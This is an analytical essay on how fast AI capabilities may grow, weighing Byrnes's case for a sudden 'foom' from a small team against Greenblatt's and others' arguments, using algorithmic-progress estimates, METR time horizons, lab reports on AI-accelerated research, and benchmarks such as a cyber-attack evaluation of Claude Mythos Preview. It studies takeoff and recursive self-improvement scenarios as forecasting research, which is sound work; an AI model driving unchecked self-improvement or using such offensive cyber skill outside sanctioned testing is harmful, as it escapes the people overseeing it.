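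But the example assumes that the first $999 billion yields nothing useful. Suppose instead that every $9.99 billion spent on the general system makes it good enough for one more task, and that adapting it to each task still costs $1 billion.

| Total spending | Tasks done by separate systems | Tasks done by a general system that is useless until complete | Tasks done by a general system that is useful in stages |
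|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| $1.05 trillion | 1 | 51 | 95 |
| $1.099 trillion | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 trillion | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both general systems finish the job with about a ninetieth of the resources that separate systems need. The system that is useful in stages automates a task every four days from the start, which is extremely fast but involves no sudden step. The step in the other column comes entirely from assuming that an unfinished general system is worthless. Language models have so far been more like the system that is useful in stages, since GPT-3 could do more than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more than GPT-3.

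### Byrnes's case for a leap

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest recent defence of the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms work, thinks the next kind of AI will not come in useful stages. He expects a small group to take two years or less to go from an obscure research project to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

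Byrnes starts from the idea of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and his evidence for it is the human cortex. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and nobody knows how it works. If any of the dozens of theories about it were correct and complete, a computer simulation based on that theory could do everything the cortex does, including invent new sciences. No simulation can do this yet, so Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm nobody has discovered. He thinks language models lack this core and that developers compensate with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

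Byrnes thinks most people underestimate what such an algorithm would do. He thinks nobody will need to do research to fit AI to each industry, whereas economists expect people to do it and many AI researchers expect AI systems to do it. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to pilot a new remote-controlled robot learns how within a few hours. He thinks one AI design could learn any job in the same way.

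This picture implies a sudden takeoff when combined with two numerical estimates. The first is that about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, will be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Byrnes estimates that training will take less than a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, mostly in 2022. He bases this on his views about which computations the brain performs. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips so that training takes weeks.

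The second estimate is that 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the new method's first impressive results from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes gives several reasons for his low figure:

- Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but becomes less help beyond what humans know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Anything that kept it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from being useful in the first place.
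- Once it reached human level, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, and copy it.
- Slow progress requires a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of one.
- If researchers got stuck, they could turn to 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

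His conclusions depend on different parts of this argument.

| Assumption | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A simple core | One discovery improves every kind of intellectual work |
| About one gaming GPU | Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and developers don't need customers to pay for data centres |
| 0 to 30 person-years | The new method goes from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less, perhaps in a single training run |

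The simple core explains why the change would be broad, but not why it would be fast. If the core needs 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, developers would have to spend years building data centres, and capability would probably grow as they built. Even if computing power is no obstacle, the remaining research might take 30,000 person-years, which would occupy 3,000 researchers for ten years. If it took only 30 person-years, fifteen people could finish it in two years.

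Byrnes says his main reason for the low research estimate is that the core is simple. The inference is weak, because an idea that is simple once explained can be hard to find. Byrnes makes this point himself to explain why nobody has discovered the core yet. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize, though the proof might turn out to be elegant. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann posed the problem, and found it with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The example still shows that effort and rewards don't guarantee a quick discovery. But Claude's part in the proof counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research tools in the same category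 as search engines.

### Why the last stretch could be slow

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that language models have a simple core too. A guide of about thirty pages could explain much of how they work, yet developers took many years to bring them to their present level. He also thought the brain looked much more complicated than a language model.

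He expected the first working version of a new method to be inefficient. It might already beat people at some tasks but need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. This need for computing power is the bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't find. Laboratories with the largest data centres would get results first. He expected somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

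Developers could also combine the new method with language models or train it partly by imitation. The brain does not learn from trillions of words of text, but a modified brain-like algorithm might benefit from them. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of general ability, and its first gains would add to the existing trend. Byrnes doubted that imitation would help. He imagined that Alice had a brain module that made her repeat whatever Bob had said in the same situation, and thought it would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that language models don't learn this way, since training on miscellaneous computer code improves their work in many other contexts.

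Byrnes had also compared his future system to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, he wrote, but making it superhuman after that takes little. Greenblatt replied that Go and chess programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, and that AlphaZero still needed substantially more computing power to go from skilled to superhuman.

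His calculation measures playing strength in standard deviations among human players. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so a program has to gain 5.5 to go from the first level to the second. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds r standard deviations, the program needs 10^(5.5/r) times as much computing power.

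| Gain from ten times the computing power | Extra computing power needed |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt estimated 2 to 4 for AlphaZero, and rounded the result to between 30 and 300 times. He expected about 1.2 for AI in general around the level of top human experts. A laboratory with a thousand times the computing power it needed for a skilled system could cross the gap at once in the first two cases but not in the third. An overhang can therefore let a system pass straight through the human range, but only if extra computing power raises its ability steeply enough.

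Byrnes also compared language models to the older Go programs and his brain-like system to AlphaGo. Greenblatt thought this analogy favoured his own view, because language models would by then be doing a large share of human work, and the new method would overtake the best humans over a year or two with the help of enormous data centres.

Another commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might combine about twenty innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared, and AI researchers who had found only some of them might already have an expensive or unskilled general intelligence. Someone replied that engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which its inventors developed it. A modern steam engine descends from cruder engines that worked, but someone copying it piece by piece may have nothing that runs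 until the last piece is in place. This is a good objection to inferring useful stages from evolution, but it applies only if researchers copy the brain piece by piece, and it doesn't show that the last piece will be quick to find.

Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He put the chance of a jump of at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10 per cent before AI fully automated AI research, and 20 per cent before vastly superhuman AI. He considered this possibility somewhat underrated.

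### Where language models' efficiency came from

The history of language models is a partial test of how much work remains after somebody finds the central idea. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) holds that researchers who work on a method soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware, which fits his expectation of a sudden takeoff. He contrasts this with the view that they need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements, which together make the method many times more efficient.

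Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, not counting the transformer and the correct settings for training it. The largest single gain, a factor of two or three, came from using only some parts of the network for each word. Better data, cheaper hardware and careful engineering account for much of the remaining improvement. For example, nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data.

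His account draws on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a factor of ten. From other research, they estimated that further innovations had contributed less than another factor of ten. Together these make a factor of less than 100, which leaves at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

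Part of the explanation is that some innovations help more at larger scales. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as older networks at the scale of 2018, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone comparing the two years would find a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

Such methods could make an overhang harder to notice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves about 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers with only a few chips might discard it. A laboratory that tried it at full scale would get a much larger gain, though it could probably predict this by first testing several intermediate sizes.

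If Byrnes is right, people found most of the core algorithm for language models early. Capability still rose over many years because developers had to build data centres, improve the training text and learn how to use both. So even a simple core algorithm with few improvements left to find can produce gradual progress if it needs a lot of computing power and data. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would need little computing power and would not rely on training data for its abilities. His case for a jump therefore depends on these two claims, which the history of language models can't confirm.

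### Self-improvement with one system or many

Recursive self-improvement could supply the missing research quickly with either architecture. Suppose AI systems can do 80 per cent of AI research ten times as fast as people, while people do the remaining 20 per cent at their usual speed. A project that used to take a year takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 years, so research runs about 3.6 times as fast. The calculation is the same whether one general system does the 80 per cent or separate tools write code, run experiments and design chips.

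The two architectures may differ in how the last 20 per cent is automated. If people automate it in four equal steps, one tool at a time, research speeds up from 3.6 times the human rate to 4.3, 5.3, 6.9 and finally 10. If all of it requires the same missing ability, one improvement to a general system could take research from 3.6 to 10 times the human rate at once, though this would be a sudden change in the rate of progress rather than a jump in capability.

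Byrnes's conclusion doesn't depend on self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, the scenario in *AI 2027* has high and rising resistance to improvement, but AI researchers overcome it by increasing their effort even faster. Byrnes expects the resistance to be low once somebody finds the right method, so an ordinary team could cause a sharp takeoff. By the time the system he envisions could do excellent AI research, it would be just as good at everything else, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

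Self-improvement matters much more to people who expect language models or their close descendants to lead to superintelligence. Some of them think it could work through better software alone, without new chips. Scale-dependent methods are a problem for this theory, because part of the past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the comparison much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such methods could support a case for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

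### Measuring progress in algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" usually means needing less computing power to train a system of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the name is somewhat misleading, because it also includes gains from better data.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Overlaps in which models were tested on which benchmarks let them compare models with no benchmark in common. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

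To separate algorithms from computing power, they used the equation

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k, from three families of Llama models each trained with a single recipe, is 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the three families gave very different values of k, and the yearly factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1, which means no progress, to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computing power needed to match a capability level other models have already reached will fall by a factor of about 20 in the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

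By Ho and colleagues' central figures, a method that made training 1,000 times more efficient would raise capability by 0.168 × log 1,000, or 1.16 units, at the same computing power. That equals about two years of progress by the best models. Greenblatt similarly equates two years of progress with a 400-fold increase in computing power and efficiency combined. So even a huge gain in efficiency would be a fairly small jump by AI Impacts' standards, if the new method otherwise behaved like existing ones. Byrnes's forecast also requires his system's ability to rise much more steeply with computing power.

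Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that algorithms now matter more than hardware. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the early work on scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. This makes premise 4 more plausible, because better algorithms can spread faster than data centres can be built. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which ideas work, so progress in algorithms may still depend on hardware even when the final training run does not.

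### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If self-improvement has begun, research should be speeding up at the companies that use AI most heavily in their own work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up as of October, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, so human attention may have limited the pace of research.

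A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, researchers may need more and more AI help just to keep progress steady. But the October report measured the rate of progress, so it is better evidence of whether that rate has changed.

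Anthropic's figures look more dramatic. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported an outside finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

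An eightfold increase in code is compatible with a twofold increase in progress. If writing code used to take 57 per cent of research time and AI made it eight times as fast, research as a whole would go twice as fast. The comparison is loose because more code does not always mean more useful work.

The finding came from METR, which evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

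A rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a better training method later than its competitors. Ho and colleagues had already found that the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but Ho and colleagues thought these models probably explained why progress after September 2024 was faster than the earlier trend. They also warned that their method detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations where none had occurred.

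In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's rate doubled only once. If reasoning training had caused the first doubling and AI assistance a second, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

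The public data can't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. Either way, the companies' rates of progress changed by a factor of about two. After a year at the doubled rate, a new system would be about one year ahead of the old trend, and users would already have had the models released during that year.

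## What AI progress from AlphaGo Zero to 2026 shows

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had a simpler design than its predecessors and played better. Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote about what it meant for their debate. AlphaGo Zero is an early test of whether a more unified architecture brings a sudden jump in capability.

### AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo had one neural network that proposed moves and another that judged positions. It first learned from games between human experts, and programmers chose some of its input features by hand. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks, dropped the hand-chosen features, and learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level after three days.

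In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on special-purpose parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, and a single laboratory built it. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. He also granted that Go is a closed game, which a program can practise alone, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

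Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as list-sorting methods, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Most useful software combines many such tools, and the main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the systems that are both strong and broad turn out to be.

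AlphaGo Zero's learning method was unified, but its trained network could play only Go. Playing chess required a new network and a new training run.

The three days measure the speed of one training run. DeepMind's paper reports that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in that time. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. With a hundredth of the computing power, the same run would have taken most of a year. Whether there was a capability jump depends on how much better each new program is than the last one. We can check that with DeepMind's own ratings, which use the Elo scale. On that scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

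| Program | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger version, trained for 40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 |

The rating rose by about 114 points a month from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Master, but by only about 36 a month from Master to AlphaGo Zero, the simplest design in the series. If the yearly record of Go programs shows a sudden jump, the better candidate is the first AlphaGo, because the best programs before it still needed a head start of several stones against professionals. Its design was more complicated than Zero's, with two networks and training on human games.

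A simple general method replaced a great deal of specialised knowledge, as Yudkowsky expected of architecture. This is weaker evidence for sudden jumps in capability, because replacing that knowledge did not cause the leap in playing strength.

### Language models on one scale

Language models are the closest thing so far to the strong and broad system that Hanson asked for, and their basic design is simple, which favours Yudkowsky. But they also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that a mind is mostly content. Whether their progress has been gradual or sudden is a separate question. It is hard to tell from any single benchmark, because models tend to go from failing a test to acing it within a year or two.

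Epoch's capability index, the scale that Ho and colleagues built, gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. The S-shaped curve it uses for scores is

score = S(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope α is large if the questions on a benchmark are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.

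Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 2. Model A scores 50 per cent on the easy test and model B scores 88 per cent, so B is one unit above A. B scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so that test is one unit harder than the easy one. Model C has taken only the hard test and scores 88 per cent, so it is one unit above B and two units above A, even though A and C have no test in common. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 scores at once. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

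Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that used images, than a single capability score predicted. But the fit is still good enough to follow a trend, as one would expect from the strong general factor in benchmark scores.

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated data in which models abruptly began to improve twice as fast, and tried to detect the change from the benchmark scores alone. With a moderate amount of noise, detection took two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

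A three-month delay is short if takeoff lasts years, but if takeoff lasts weeks, as Yudkowsky expected, the warning would come too late. The warning would also be uncertain, because the method often raised false alarms.

### Reasoning models: a step and a faster trend

The method tests for a change of slope, so a single large step could look like a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to distinguish the two. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep.

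So there was a step as well as a change of rate. Ho and colleagues' figures roughly show the size of the step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a capability of 1.81, and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model released that September, has 2.16. At the earlier rate of 0.35 units a year, that gain would have taken a year, but it took three months, so the step was equivalent to about nine months of progress.

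Reasoning models are ordinary transformers with additional training, so this jump needed no new architecture in the narrow sense. Yudkowsky could still call it an insight into thinking in general, since it helped with both mathematics and programming. Christiano could answer that a weaker version came first. People had been getting better answers since 2022 by asking models to write out their working.

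The gain was also less general than the first three measures suggest. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and automatically reward a model for correct ones. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have been missed.

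### Time horizons

METR's time horizons express progress in more familiar units. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed experts on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and looked for the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. In symbols,

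chance of success = S(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

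Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old pace but took 20. The best models of November 2026 were therefore about 13 months ahead of the old trend. This comparison is rough because the latest figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

This lead built up over many releases. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for horizons at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought there was a reasonable case that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, as companies trained much larger models and greatly expanded their reasoning training. Progress sped up, but there was no very large jump.

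One of the bigger single steps came in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. At the seven-month doubling pace, that increase would take almost nine months, which would put Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of the trend. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true step could have been close to zero or several times larger. The interval was wide because there were few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the others.

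Time horizons are better evidence about the rate of progress than about the size of any one step. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

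Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving system will seem to jump through that range, as it would through any cluster of equally hard tasks.

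Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. Measuring a jump in years of progress doesn't fully avoid this problem. If the horizon goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours in successive years, the last step is one year of progress when measured in doublings but two years when measured in hours, because it adds 4 hours and the previous step added 2.

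The same general models improved unevenly in 2025 and 2026. METR also gave them tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakens the inference that because one architecture can do all of these jobs, it will improve suddenly at all of them together.

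### Gears, dials and cheetahs

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky again compared the pattern he expected to adding a gear, after which things start to happen and build on one another. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50 per cent, which makes everything happen 50 per cent faster. The time horizons look more like the dial, as does METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

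None of this refutes Yudkowsky, since he allowed that the gear might turn slowly at first. His comparison with cheetahs is easier to test. For most of history, general intelligence did not make humans faster than cheetahs, and an investor who cared about speed would have paid for better muscles and tendons. Humans became faster only when they were intelligent enough to build vehicles, which was very late. Yudkowsky thought investors might likewise fund specialised AI while general AI stayed unprofitable until shortly before it changed everything.

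Language models, by contrast, were already useful for writing and programming when they were weak in most other ways, and they attracted enormous investment. Christiano had predicted that general AI would be mediocre before it was great, and that the mediocre version would be very valuable for research. So far that looks right. The main way to defend the comparison is to argue, as Byrnes does, that language models are themselves the cheetahs and that the decisive kind of AI is still obscure.

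### When a new component arrives

A smooth trend can also be made of a few large contributions that happen to overlap. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed in February 2026 that METR's trend is of this kind. They split a model's horizon h into two components that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂r)

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning training, which is zero if the model has had none. Each follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing quickly at first and then levelling off. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much b and r contribute.

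Suppose that b stays fixed and γ₂ is 9. The horizon grows tenfold over two years if reasoning training improves from 0 to 1 in that time, but it grows tenfold at once if reasoning training arrives fully developed. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether a new component brings a jump depends on how mature it is when it is first used.

Ge and colleagues fitted the model to the horizons of 15 leading systems and estimated that growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. Gains from reasoning then became the main source of growth and kept the total rising. By this account, a major new component mostly continued a trend that would otherwise have flattened.

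They also proved, more generally, that if ability is the product of several S-shaped components that mature one after another, it grows exponentially at first, grows more slowly as each component matures, and levels off after the last one. Steady exponential growth therefore requires a steady supply of new components. Hanson could easily accept this, since he expects many contributions from many people. Yudkowsky could point out that two or three components produced most of the growth, and that the curve was smooth only because one component sped up as another leveled off.

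The evidence for the model is thin. It fits the data somewhat better than METR's exponential curve, but it has more adjustable numbers, and Ge and colleagues had no separate data to test it on. It predicted that growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026 and that the total would fall behind METR's exponential from July, but in November Kinniment and colleagues still found horizons doubling every 3.6 months. A simpler version, with a single S-shaped curve, did worse. Its midpoint was June 2025, when the best horizons were under two hours. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, so its ceiling was roughly four hours, which models had passed by early 2026.

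The two-component model could still hold if a third component has appeared, since Ge and colleagues said that growth would continue as long as breakthroughs did. AI's own contribution to AI research is one candidate. But unless someone can identify the new component and measure it separately, almost any result could be reconciled with the model in this way.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at attacking software. Many people called it a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the leap by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the general one. Most of them measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early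 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Seven months is a real but small jump by historical standards. The jumps Grace counted as large in other technologies were each worth more than a century of progress. The seven-month jump may have felt larger because AI moves so fast. If horizons double every four months, a seven-month jump means tasks more than three times as long.

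The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

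Mythos Preview did stand out from earlier models on one test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks in which an AI has to break into a whole network step by step. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A multi-step attack fails if any step fails, so a lead of a few months in the underlying skills can turn constant failure into occasional success.

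Christiano's side can point to the small size of the lead, with GPT-5.5 close behind. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the practical consequences came without a ten-year jump. Both are right, because the first point is about ability and the second is about outcomes. Neither point depends on architecture, since the same thing could have happened with a specialised hacking program.

### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, comes closer to measuring whether AI can replace human workers. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients have paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. A project may require an agent to understand a brief, use several kinds of software and notice its own mistakes. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude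 Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The last column of the table shows what these scores would mean if every project had ten parts, all equally hard and all essential.

| | Projects done to a professional standard | Success rate on each part |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 21% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 92% |

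On this assumption, success on each part grew by a third, while the share of finished projects grew more than sixteenfold. A strict measure makes steady improvement look abrupt here, as it does with many emergent abilities.

The size of the last step also depends on the scale. Opus 5.5 dates from September 2026. If 21 per cent was the best score then, the index had been rising by about 1.7 points a month, and the next 20 points, gained in two months, equal a year of progress at that rate. But percentages near zero tend to rise slowly even when ability rises steadily. If we convert the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, the same step equals between four and five months of progress.

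A score of 41.3 per cent means that most projects were still not completed to a professional standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. A single general system can lead on almost every benchmark and still have a weakness that stops it from replacing a person.

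### The Olympiad bet

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found one near-term question they disagreed on, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano later confirmed that a prediction market on the question should pay out for yes.

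Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had said in advance that he expected to raise his chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to perhaps 50, or by somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. The 2025 models solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, which Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance of being solved.

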